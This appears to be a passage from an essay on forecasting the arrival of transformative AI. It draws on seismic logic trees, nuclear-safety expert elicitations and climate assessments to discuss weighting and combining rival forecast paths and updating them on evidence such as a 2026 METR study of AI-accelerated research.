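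Weighting within paths has weaknesses. An expert who gives the slow path a 2% chance may not have thought much about its dates, so the analyst should also reduce the weight of that expert's answers on the slow path. Dividing the panel's attention between two paths can leave few well-considered forecasts for each, which makes the optimised cut-off even more likely to give one person all the weight. A fixed, low cut-off like the one Bamber and colleagues used is better here. If only one path comes true, nobody can score the dates forecast for the other.

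If the experts gave only overall dates, the analyst can't separate the paths, but can still sort the experts by the path they seem to favour and compare each path's share of the weight before and after performance weighting. If one path's share drops from half to almost nothing, the analyst should publish the equally weighted forecast alongside the performance-weighted one and say which seed questions caused the drop.

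## Setting and revising the probability of each path

Track records can help an analyst choose dates within a path, but the analyst still needs a probability for the path itself. Seismologists have a similar problem when they estimate how hard the ground might shake under a nuclear plant. They have several models of how shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake, but the models disagree, and they have few recordings of the rare, strong earthquakes that matter most.

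### Logic trees

Seismologists arrange rival models in a logic tree, which splits into branches wherever more than one answer is defensible. In the documentation for OpenQuake, a program for hazard calculations, a branch is a model or parameter value with a weight. The weights at each split add up to 1, and the weight of a complete route through the tree is the product of the weights along it. For each route, the analyst calculates a hazard curve, which gives the probability that shaking will exceed each strength in a given year.

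A tree for transformative AI could have two splits. The first is whether AI built with current methods automates AI research. If it does, the second is whether transformative AI follows within a few years or only after a long delay. An expert who gives automation a 70% chance, and transformative AI a 70% chance of following within a few years if automation happens, gives the fast path 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

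### How the SSHAC process sets weights

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard in the central and eastern United States reached very different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose name became the name of the procedure it designed. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, describe four levels of study. A level 3 study, one of the two most thorough kinds, works roughly like this:

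1. A small team of evaluators gathers the relevant data, models and methods, with help from a workshop of specialists.
2. At another workshop, the people who proposed the rival models defend them against each other and the team.
3. The team builds a logic tree and gives the branches preliminary weights.
4. At a final workshop, independent reviewers challenge the tree, and the team revises it.
5. The team writes down its reasons for every weight and for every model it left out.

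The team aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. According to the guidelines, no quantitative test can show whether a team has succeeded. Confidence in the result has to come from the procedure and the reviewers, who may share the blind spots of their field.

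A SSHAC team has the people who favour a model argue for it and others who have heard all the arguments set the weights, rather than taking a vote. Under the guidelines, a team should leave out models it considers indefensible instead of giving them small weights to appear inclusive. But distributions tend to be too narrow, according to the guidelines, partly because the published models may not cover all the possibilities, so a team may build new ones.

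The guidelines recommend showing early results only relative to a base case, without the actual strength of shaking, to stop evaluators from adjusting their weights until the hazard looks right. A team working on AI could easily take a similar precaution by setting the path probabilities before anyone calculates the combined median date. The guidelines also list common biases, including the tendency to overestimate the chance of an event because there is a "good story" about it. Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* could encourage this bias.

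### The mean or a percentile

A logic tree produces many hazard curves, and engineers need one number. Suppose three models give the following annual chances of shaking strong enough to damage a plant:

| Model | Weight | Annual chance of damaging shaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

The weighted mean is about 1 in 7,400, while the median is 1 in 100,000. Model C has a tenth of the weight but contributes about three-quarters of the mean.

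In 2005 the journal *Earthquake Spectra* published an exchange about whether to use the mean or a percentile. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued against the mean because extreme branches with small weights can dominate it. They regarded the weights as ratings of the models' merit, not true probabilities, and preferred a percentile chosen to match the confidence a project needs. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean as the right basis for decisions. Roger Musson also argued against percentiles.

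For a planner, the mean is the better choice if the weights really are probabilities, because by the law of total probability it is then the probability of arrival. Percentiles also depend on how the analyst describes the uncertainty. In the two-path example, the mean probability of arrival by 2045 is 51%. If every expert gives the two paths even odds, every percentile is 51% too. If the experts form two camps of equal size, the 25th percentile is 2% and the 75th is almost 100%. Percentiles are therefore useful for describing disagreement.

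Abrahamson and Bommer's worry about small weights is less serious for forecasts of AI arrival dates. Earthquake models can differ by a factor of a hundred, but a cumulative probability can't exceed 100%, so a branch with 10% of the weight can add at most 10 percentage points to the combined forecast. One branch can still supply nearly all of the probability in the earliest years, though. In the two-path example, the fast path contributes almost all of the 8% chance of arrival before 2030.

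### Why a share of experts is not a probability

The best-known figure on whether current methods are enough comes from a survey of 475 people for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Because this figure is a share of respondents, it does not translate directly into a 76% probability that AGI needs something new.

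But the survey doesn't show what probability each person would have given to scaling working. If the 76% who thought it unlikely would have said 25% on average, and everyone else 70%, the overall average is 36%. If the two groups would have said 5% and 60%, it is 18%. The average probability that scaling fails could therefore be 64%, 82% or another value.

The respondents also share much of their training and evidence. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 475 opinions is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, and adding people with the same background would hardly help. A SSHAC team would ask what arguments the 76% rely on and how well each one has held up. If most of them doubt current methods for the same two or three reasons, the team has only those reasons to weigh, however many people repeat them.

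Seismologists can make the same mistake when they weight models. If three of four published models were fitted to mostly the same recordings, giving each of the four a weight of 25% counts the shared recordings three times.

Even if an analyst knew the probability that scaling fails, it would not be the probability of the slow path, because AI built with current methods might itself find the missing idea. The survey is also out of date, since respondents answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. It shows that many researchers doubted scaling at the time, but an analyst can't use it to set the probability of a path today.

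### Revising the weights when nothing happens

Once the paths have probabilities, Bayes' rule says how new evidence should change them. If path *i* has probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and gives the evidence a probability *L*<sub>*i*</sub>, known as its likelihood, the new probability of the path is

*p*<sub>*i*</sub>*L*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + …).

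The simplest evidence is that transformative AI has not arrived yet. On the fast path in the two-path example, there is a 2.3% chance of no arrival by the start of 2036. On the slow path, that chance is 99.9%. The fast path's new probability is 0.5 × 2.3% ÷ (0.5 × 2.3% + 0.5 × 99.9%), or about 2%. The same calculation for other years gives:

| No arrival by the start of | Fast path | Median date |
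| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 50% | 2038 |
| 2030 | 46% | 2051 |
| 2032 | 33% | 2057 |
| 2034 | 14% | 2060 |
| 2036 | 2% | 2062 |

The median shifts a lot before the weights change much. By 2030 the probability of the fast path has fallen by only four percentage points, but the median has crossed the trough between the two peaks and moved 13 years later.

The fast path's fall to 2% depends on the thin tail of its bell curve. If its supporters had left a 10% chance of arrival after 2036, the path would keep a probability of about 9%. The fall also depends on supporters keeping their original dates. If they move the dates back two years whenever two years pass, the path will never lose probability, so an analyst should record each path's dates in advance.

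### Revising the weights on an indicator

Indicators can help a planner learn about the paths before 2036 if they are more likely on one path than on another. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make people rethink long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

Suppose the indicator is AI completing such projects by the end of 2027, and that it has an 80% chance on the fast path and a 40% chance on the slow one. Both likelihoods are invented. If AI succeeds, the fast path rises to 0.5 × 80% ÷ (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%), or 67%, and the median date moves from 2038 to 2033. If it fails, the fast path drops to 25% and the median moves to 2059. (These figures ignore the small effect of the time that passes before the result is known.)

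Overall, AI has a 60% chance of succeeding, which would raise the fast path's probability to 67%, and a 40% chance of failing, which would lower it to 25%. The average of these revised probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 60% × 67% + 40% × 25% = 50%, the fast path's starting probability. This weighted average always equals the starting probability, so an analyst who expects the next indicator to raise the fast path's probability on average should raise it now.

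Odds are often easier to work with. The evidence multiplies them by the ratio of the likelihoods, which here is 2 to 1. A sceptic who gave the fast path 10% would move to 18%, and an enthusiast at 90% would move to 95%. They can agree on the ratio and still hold very different probabilities, so it makes sense for them to discuss the ratio separately from their starting points.

Combining different versions of the slow path can exaggerate the effect of repeated good news. Suppose the slow path's 40% chance of success is an average of two equally likely versions. In one, current methods stall soon and AI has a 10% chance of succeeding. In the other, they stall later and the chance is 70%. A single success raises the fast path to 67%, but it also makes the early stall unlikely, so a second success, on a similar but separate indicator, raises the fast path only to 72%. An analyst who kept using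 40% for the slow path would get 80%.

One trend can also have several explanations. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, and by late 2025 that length seemed to be doubling every 3.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, says that at least one of three explanations must be true: the benchmarks could top out without leading to AGI, the trend is temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. Only the last is the fast path, so continued doubling is weak evidence for it until the other explanations predict a slowdown.

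### The METR estimate of November 2026

Most revisions change numbers inside a model. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But by April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's task lengths were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the automated coder with three methods, based on task lengths, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They took the similar dates these gave as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. But all three methods set the same input to the same model, so their agreement didn't test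 the rest of the model.

On 5 November, METR published its study of Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model abilities had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year since. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

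The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) suggests that the lower figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low or its models being less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

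Five days later, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Taking 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 gives the same figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress this much five months later. In the group's August forecasts, even the most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

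All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their methods put the superhuman researcher at various dates:

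| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Existing model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

This is less independent support than four methods would normally provide, because all of them rely heavily on information about one company.

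Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the METR study the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling research labour. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, their contribution is √(labour × experimental compute), so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates 10 times for today. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12 times, though Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may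 be too optimistic.

### When every path did badly

Bayes' rule compares the listed paths only with each other. Suppose a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance on the fast path and a 0.5% chance on the slow path. These likelihoods are again invented, though 4% is close to Kokotajlo's figure. If the analyst accepts that the speed-up happened, the fast path's probability rises from 50% to 89%. This looks like strong support for the fast path, even though its supporters thought the event very unlikely.

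The result changes if the analyst had reserved 5% for the possibility that the right path was not on the list. An unlisted path has no definite likelihood, but 30% will do for illustration:

| Path | Before | Chance of the observation | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 47.5% | 4% | 52% |
| Slow | 47.5% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Not on the list | 5% | 30% | 41% |

The observation still makes the slow path much less likely, but much of the probability goes to an account that nobody has written down. Under that account, transformative AI could arrive earlier than on the fast path, or later if whatever made progress so fast soon runs out. The analyst therefore has to look for the missing account before trusting the new weights. The SSHAC guidelines similarly note that earthquake recordings that fundamentally contradict all current models can make it necessary to revisit the whole analysis.

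Reserving 5% in this way doesn't break the rule against token weights for indefensible models, because it is defensible to think that a list of paths is incomplete. The analyst should judge surprise by the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, because any exact value is improbable on every path. Even if the list is complete, an analyst who tracks 25 independent indicators should expect about one surprise at the 4% level.

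Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model and considered changing its parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. The February 2027 date in the table above comes from keeping the old model and discarding the simulations that don't match the new estimate. This applies Bayes' rule correctly if the model's structure is right, but it leaves only simulations that were unlikely under the model. The date also depends on what else the simulations must match, and moves later if they must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

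The other possibility is that the measurement is wrong. Everyone observed METR's estimate in November, so the likelihood on each path should be the probability that METR would report that estimate. Suppose METR would certainly report a speed-up of 1.7 if it were real, but would also have a 10% chance of reporting one if it weren't. The report then has a likelihood of 13.6% on the fast path and 10.5% on the slow one, and the probability of the fast path rises only from 50% to 57%. Because so much of the evidence is redacted, people who trust METR to different degrees can reasonably update by very different amounts.

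### People who updated less

Some people changed their forecasts less because they had expected the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had already made major ones when the laboratories described their own acceleration. He notes that six weeks earlier, documentation for an Anthropic model had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Someone who has already counted the laboratories' statements should count only what METR added, which is mainly an outside check.

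Others question which part of the tree the evidence affects. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Better AI had clearly produced more research labour than Davidson expected. The doubled pace also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would immediately cancel most of the benefit. But the shortage could still become serious later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. Davidson adds that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration should conclude that progress is easier than they thought, since something must have caused it.

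In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable doing so. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation for the speed-up, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments is a likely explanation. In Cotra's formula, more experimental compute has the same effect as more labour, so it could account for some of the speed-up without any help from AI. Tadepalli also objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this automation could happen soon but expect the delay to come afterwards, for example because AI needs data from fields where data is slow to collect.

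Tadepalli's second objection limits how far the probability of the fast path can rise in the two-split tree described earlier. If METR's study raises the probability of automation from 70% to 95% and leaves the chance of a quick follow-through at 70%, the probability of the fast path rises from 49% to 67%. Even if automation were certain, that probability couldn't exceed 70% without evidence about what happens after automation.

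## Deciding whether to combine rival models at all

An analyst who has a probability for each path can combine the paths into one forecast, but it may be better to keep them separate. Nuclear engineers and climate scientists have often worked with expert panels split between rival models. Some averaged the experts' answers, while others published each expert's view without combining them.

### Six experts and a steel shell

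In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants. One of them, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, has a Mark I containment, an early design with a steel shell, or liner, close to the reactor. In a severe accident the core could melt through the bottom of the reactor vessel and flow across the concrete floor to the shell. If the molten core was still hot enough to melt or weaken the steel, radioactive material could escape early in the accident.

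Six specialists gave the probability of a breach in 48 cases, which differed in such things as how fast the molten material came out and whether there was water on the floor. The NRC's *Appendix C* to the study reports that most answers were close to 0 or 1. In two cases where the material came out slowly, the experts split like this:

| Floor | Experts who said 1 | Experts who said 0 | Average |
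| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Covered with water | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

The experts broadly agreed on the temperature at which the shell would fail, but disagreed about whether the spread of the molten material depends mainly on how easily it flows or on how quickly it loses heat. Kazimi, a panel member, had already published a model of the cooling in *On the Liner Failure Potential in MARK-1 Boiling Water Reactors* (1989). He found that the material might freeze before it reached the shell, particularly if it came out at a moderate rate. Specifying the conditions more precisely did not settle the disagreement, because experts gave opposite answers for the same conditions.

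The NRC weighted the six experts equally, which gave an average probability of 0.5 that the shell would fail. Because the shell would either fail or hold, the NRC let it fail in half of its simulations and hold in the other half. Suppose an accident harms 1,000 people if the shell fails and 100 if it holds. Putting the average into every simulation would give 550 each time, while the NRC's method gives 1,000 in half of them and 100 in the rest. The mean is 550 either way, but only the NRC's results show that 550 is not a possible outcome.

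The mean still depended heavily on how the panel split. The NRC estimated a 56% chance that the containment would fail early if the core was damaged, but a 20% chance if the shell were certain to hold. Breaches of the shell accounted for about 70% of the plant's estimated risk of fatal cancers.

A three-to-three split is weak evidence for a probability of 50%. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, explain that the study's organisers chose experts to promote diversity of opinion, so the number on each side depends partly on whom they invited.

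The averages are also misleading about what would help. Five of the six experts thought water on the floor made no difference in these two cases, and the sixth thought it determined whether there would be a breach, but averaging their answers makes water appear to cut the chance of a breach by a third. Readers can see this only because the NRC published the individual answers. It did the same for other panels in the study. For the panel on events inside the reactor vessel, *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, by Harper, Breeding and colleagues, gives each expert's raw answers as well as the combined distributions.

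Theofanous and colleagues then studied the physics instead of polling more experts. In *The probability of liner failure in a Mark-I containment, Part 1* (1993), they modelled the steps by which molten material reaches the shell and used probabilities for the uncertain parts. They allowed for qualitatively different scenarios where the models were in doubt. They also asked experts to comment on the complete study and published the comments with it. A follow-up report, *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner* (1993), added evaluations of parts of the problem by four other groups and declared the issue resolved.

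They concluded that a breach is very unlikely with water on the floor and very likely without it. If that is right, the panel's average was too low for the dry floor and too high for the wet one. The expert who changed sides when water was added came closest in the two cases above, but had a sixth of the weight. Breaches still mattered after the dispute was resolved. In a later NRC study of uncertainty in severe accidents, the size of the hole melted in the shell was among the inputs that most affected how much radioactive material escaped and when.

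Researchers can study some of the disagreements behind the rival paths to transformative AI, even though nobody can run an experiment on which path leads there. For example, they can study whether a shortage of computing power for experiments slows AI research when labour becomes plentiful. A clear result would be more useful than a better average of opinions on the question.

### Twelve experts and a broken pipe

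US regulations required a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with the sudden, complete break of its largest pipe. Such a break is extremely unlikely, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered basing the rule on a smaller one. It asked a panel of twelve experts to estimate how often breaks of each size would happen, and published the results in 2008 as *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829).

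The experts agreed on most of the technical issues, but their numbers differed so much that the 95% confidence intervals for the group's estimates spanned up to three orders of magnitude. The NRC's main estimates used the geometric mean. Its 95% value, for instance, was the geometric mean of the experts' 95% values. This is quantile averaging on a log scale, so disagreement between experts does not widen the combined distribution. The NRC showed the disagreement separately, as the confidence intervals. For pressurised water reactors, the most common type, the estimates were:

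| Break at least this wide | Median, per million years of operation | Mean | 95% value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 inches | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 inches | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 14 inches | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 31 inches | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

The NRC also tried mixing the experts' distributions (the linear pool) and taking arithmetic means. Both gave significantly higher means and 95% values. The choice of combination method affected the results more than any other choice in the analysis.

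The effect can be large. Suppose eleven experts expect 0.1 breaks per million years and a twelfth expects 100. The geometric mean is 0.18 and the arithmetic mean is 8.4, 47 times as high. The threshold under discussion was one break in 100,000 years, or ten per million years. The table's mean for a 7-inch break is well below that threshold, but a method that gave a mean six and a half times as high would put it above.

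The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) objected to the geometric mean. In a 2005 letter to the NRC's chairman, *Revised Draft NUREG Report*, it pointed out that NUREG-1150 had averaged the experts' probabilities and that the new method was less conservative. It suggested that the NRC avoid the dispute by choosing a break size larger than any of the methods gave at the threshold. The NRC would have to justify choosing a smaller size.

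Brothers (2005), an outside reviewer, defended the geometric mean in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, arguing that one person with an extreme answer should not determine the group's result. The usual case for the arithmetic mean assumes that every expert is equally qualified on every question, which was doubtful here. Brothers also thought that no rule suits every situation and that any choice involves judgement.

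Doubts about someone's expertise are a reason to give that person less weight, but the geometric mean reduces the influence of any very high answer, whoever gives it, and increases the influence of a very low one. If the twelfth expert in the invented panel had said 0.0001 instead of 100, the arithmetic mean would be 0.092 and the geometric mean 0.056. If each expert has an equal chance of being right, the expected number of breaks is the arithmetic mean, however odd the highest answer looks.

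The geometric estimates agreed fairly well with experience. For small breaks in boiling water reactors, the mean estimate was 6.5 in 10,000 years and the observed rate was 5.5. For pressurised reactors, the estimate was about twice the observed rate. But no larger breaks have happened, so this comparison can't show which method is right for the sizes the experts disagreed about most.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to recommend one set of estimates for every purpose. Its staff called the averaging method the most controversial part of the report, NUREG-1829, and said they couldn't choose a method without knowing the details of each application. *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on Draft Final NUREG-1829* (Shukla, 2008) reports that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advised basing decisions on the results of all the methods and writing consistent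 guidelines for the whole agency. The staff agreed to the first recommendation and said that guidance might be useful.

Users still needed a number. A more recent NRC analysis, which adds operating experience up to mid-2024, starts from the geometric mean of the experts' results. This shows how a figure that came with a warning can become the default, though there may be good reasons for the choice.

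### What the NRC advises now

In November 2024 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255). Analysts still normally aim for a single distribution that represents the views of the technical community. But the guidance tells them to try out the preliminary distribution on the decision it is meant for, which can show how much the dissenting views matter. They must also keep every expert's answers and explain how they treated outliers.

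If the experts disagree too widely for one figure to represent their views, analysts should document the reasons for the disagreement and report each significantly different view separately. Users can then use the views directly in their own calculations or treat them as the extremes in a sensitivity analysis.

The guidance leaves the argument over averaging unsettled. It cites studies that favour different rules under different conditions, and lists advice on weighting experts as future work. It also reports that analysts on one of the NRC's own projects fitted a standard curve to the experts' answers so that existing software could use them. In a few cases the curve may have hidden several peaks that represented "distinct, competing 'models of the world'". A gamma curve fitted to the two-path example also hides its separate peaks.

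Among the objections to combining experts that the guidance passes on, the most fundamental comes from David Keith, a climate scientist.

### Keith's argument

In 1995 Morgan and Keith published *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, based on interviews with 16 leading US climate scientists. They asked, among other things, how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Most expected a few degrees and gave wide ranges, but one expected about 0.3°C and gave a very narrow range. Morgan and Keith showed the 16 distributions side by side and did not combine them.

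A linear pool would have given the dissenter's view a probability of about 6%, because the dissenter was one of 16 people on the panel. If Morgan and Keith had interviewed only eight people, including the dissenter, the probability would have been 12.5% on the same evidence about the climate.

Keith made the general argument in a 1996 essay, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* As NRC summarises it, combining experts assumes that the panel covers the full range of possible answers in the right proportions, but the share of experts who hold a view is "not proportional to the probability of that view being correct". Equal weights are generally inappropriate because there are never enough people with deep knowledge of a subject for a representative sample.

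The argument is strongest when experts hold different models, because another interview then mostly reveals which model one more person prefers.

Keith objects to treating the share of experts who favor a model as the probability that the model is right. That objection does not apply to weights that a team sets by judging the case for each model, as seismologists do for their logic trees, so it does not rule out giving the fast path a probability.

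### The Atlantic circulation

Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues (2007) also kept experts' judgements separate in *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation to climate change*. This circulation carries warm water north near the Atlantic's surface and cold water back south at depth. It might collapse if warming and fresh water made the surface water in the northern Atlantic too light to sink.

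Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 12 climate scientists, who disagreed about which physical processes drive the Atlantic overturning circulation and how much each matters. All 12 expected the circulation to weaken as greenhouse gases increased. Asked to assume 4°C of warming by 2100, eight put the probability of triggering a collapse clearly above zero, including three who put it above 40%. The other four thought it was close to zero.

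The average of these answers would be at least 10%, since the three experts who answered above 40% contribute that much on their own. Readers who saw only the average couldn't tell whether all the experts saw a modest risk or a few saw a large one. Whether that matters depends on the decision. A fisheries agency preparing for a weaker circulation could act on the agreement of all 12 experts. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a collapse needs a single probability, which the separate answers don't provide.

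### Sea level and low confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) chose something in between in its sixth assessment report (2021). Its main projections of sea level include only processes it thinks scientists understand reasonably well. With very high emissions, they give a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres above the 1995–2014 average by 2100.

Some processes could make the ice sheets shrink much faster. For example, tall cliffs of ice might collapse under their own weight, exposing more cliffs behind them. The IPCC put such possibilities in a separate projection labelled "low confidence", which draws on a model of collapsing cliffs and on the panel of ice-sheet experts questioned in 2018. The corresponding range is 0.63 to 1.60 metres, and the 95% value is about 2.3 metres. The IPCC did not say how likely these processes were, so nobody can combine the two projections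 into a single distribution.

This keeps a speculative model from changing the main projection. People planning something that must not flood, such as a nuclear plant, still learn that a rise of about 2 metres is possible. But they have to decide how seriously to take that possibility. One engineer may ignore a result labelled "low confidence", while another may treat it as the worst case and build for it.

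The IPCC also had several methods of projecting the ice sheets for its main range, and it did not average them. It used a probability box, which is a pair of limits on the cumulative probability:

*F*<sub>low</sub>(*t*) ≤ *F*(*t*) ≤ *F*<sub>high</sub>(*t*).

For sea level, *t* is a height instead of a year. The IPCC took the bottom of its likely range from the method with the lowest value and the top from the method with the highest. The box means only that the right distribution lies somewhere between the limits.

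An analyst can draw a similar box for transformative AI. In the two-path example, the limits depend on how much the analyst is willing to assume about the paths' probabilities:

| Arrival by | Fast path anywhere from 0% to 100% | Fast path between 30% and 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2035 | 0.04–93% | 28–65% |
| 2045 | 1.7–100% | 31–71% |
| 2060 | 40–100% | 58–82% |

The box is almost useless before 2060 if we assume nothing about the weights. The narrower box is more informative, and analysts may be able to agree on a range even if they can't agree on a single probability.

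A box can hide the two peaks because it only limits the cumulative probability at each date. The single-peaked curve that quantile averaging produces fits inside the wider box. The narrower box excludes that curve but still allows the probability of arrival to jump from 28% by 2035 to 71% by 2045. No mixture of the paths with weights in that range puts more than about 5% of its probability between those dates. The box therefore does not replace the distributions for the separate paths.

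### The case for one forecast

A planner who compares two actions usually wants to know which is better on average, and averages need probabilities. If *V*<sub>fast</sub> is the value of an action on the fast path and *V*<sub>slow</sub> its value on the slow path, the expected value is

*V* = *p* × *V*<sub>fast</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *V*<sub>slow</sub>.

A decision based on the forecast still depends on *p*, even if the forecast leaves it out. Someone who spends a budget on preparing for 2032 instead of 2062 is acting as if the fast path had at least a certain probability, even if they never state it. Readers who must choose the weights themselves will often know less than the analyst, and may pick the path that suits them. When articles about the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a date, most reported only the earlier of its two headline dates.

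Presenting the forecasts separately also implies weights, even if the analyst doesn't intend it. Two forecasts shown side by side look equally likely, and one placed in a footnote looks negligible. An analyst who thinks one forecast is less likely than the other but not negligible should give it a probability, even a rough one.

According to Brothers, the decision analyst Peter Morris objected that a pooled forecast is nobody's belief. This objection hardly matters for a mixture of paths, since a planner can adopt the mixture as their own forecast.

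### The case for several forecasts

The probabilities assigned to the paths are much harder to defend than the dates within each path, but a single combined forecast makes both look equally authoritative. If the analyst reports the paths separately, a reader who disagrees with the analyst's 50% can change it to 20% and recalculate in a minute. The analyst can do the same when new evidence arrives, as it did in November 2026. Nobody can reliably recover the paths from the combined distribution alone.

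A combined distribution of dates also leaves out the other differences between the paths. On the fast path, transformative AI probably comes from a few companies with enormous stocks of today's chips. On the slow path, it may come from an idea nobody has had yet, perhaps on different hardware and in a different country. A government considering rules for large computing clusters needs to know that early arrival and large clusters go together. If it takes only the dates from the forecast and estimates the importance of clusters separately, it will overestimate how useful the rules would be if AI arrives late and underestimate how useful they would be if it arrives early.

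The NRC avoided a similar mistake by following each simulated accident from start to finish. When the shell failed in a simulation, everything later in that simulation followed from the failure, and the NRC averaged the results only at the end. An analyst can likewise keep the paths to transformative AI separate throughout the calculation and combine their consequences at the end if a decision requires it.

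Another option is to keep the models separate. Brothers mentions that Morgan and the risk analyst Max Henrion recommended sensitivity analysis instead of a combined estimate when experts can't reach a consensus. This works well if every view leads to the same decision. If the views lead to different decisions, someone still has to choose between them, though the analysis shows how much is at stake in the disagreement.

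### Testing whether the decision needs the weights

An analyst can find out whether a combined forecast is necessary by working through the decision on each path:

1. Calculate the value of every option on each path, using only that path's dates.
2. If the same option is best on every path, choose it and don't combine the forecasts.
3. Otherwise, find the probabilities at which the best option changes.
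4. If all the probabilities that informed people defend lead to the same option, choose that one.
5. If they don't, combine the paths using the best available probabilities, and say at what point the choice would change.

The second step works because the expected value of each option changes linearly with *p*. An option that is best when *p* is 0% and when *p* is 100% is therefore also best at every value in between.

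Suppose a foundation has money to spend on making AI safer, and its staff estimate the value of four plans. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Value on the fast path | Value on the slow path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spend everything by 2030 | 100 | 30 |
| Train researchers who will do their best work after 2040 | 20 | 60 |
| Split the money between those two | 70 | 55 |
| Build a programme that will be ready in 2038 | 5 | 50 |

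No plan is best on both paths, so the foundation goes to the third step. Training researchers is best if the fast path's probability is below 9%, splitting the money is best from 9% to 45%, and spending early is best above 45%. If the advisers' estimates all fall between 55% and 80%, the foundation should spend early and doesn't need to agree on an exact probability. If their estimates run from 20% to 60%, it needs to settle on a single probability.

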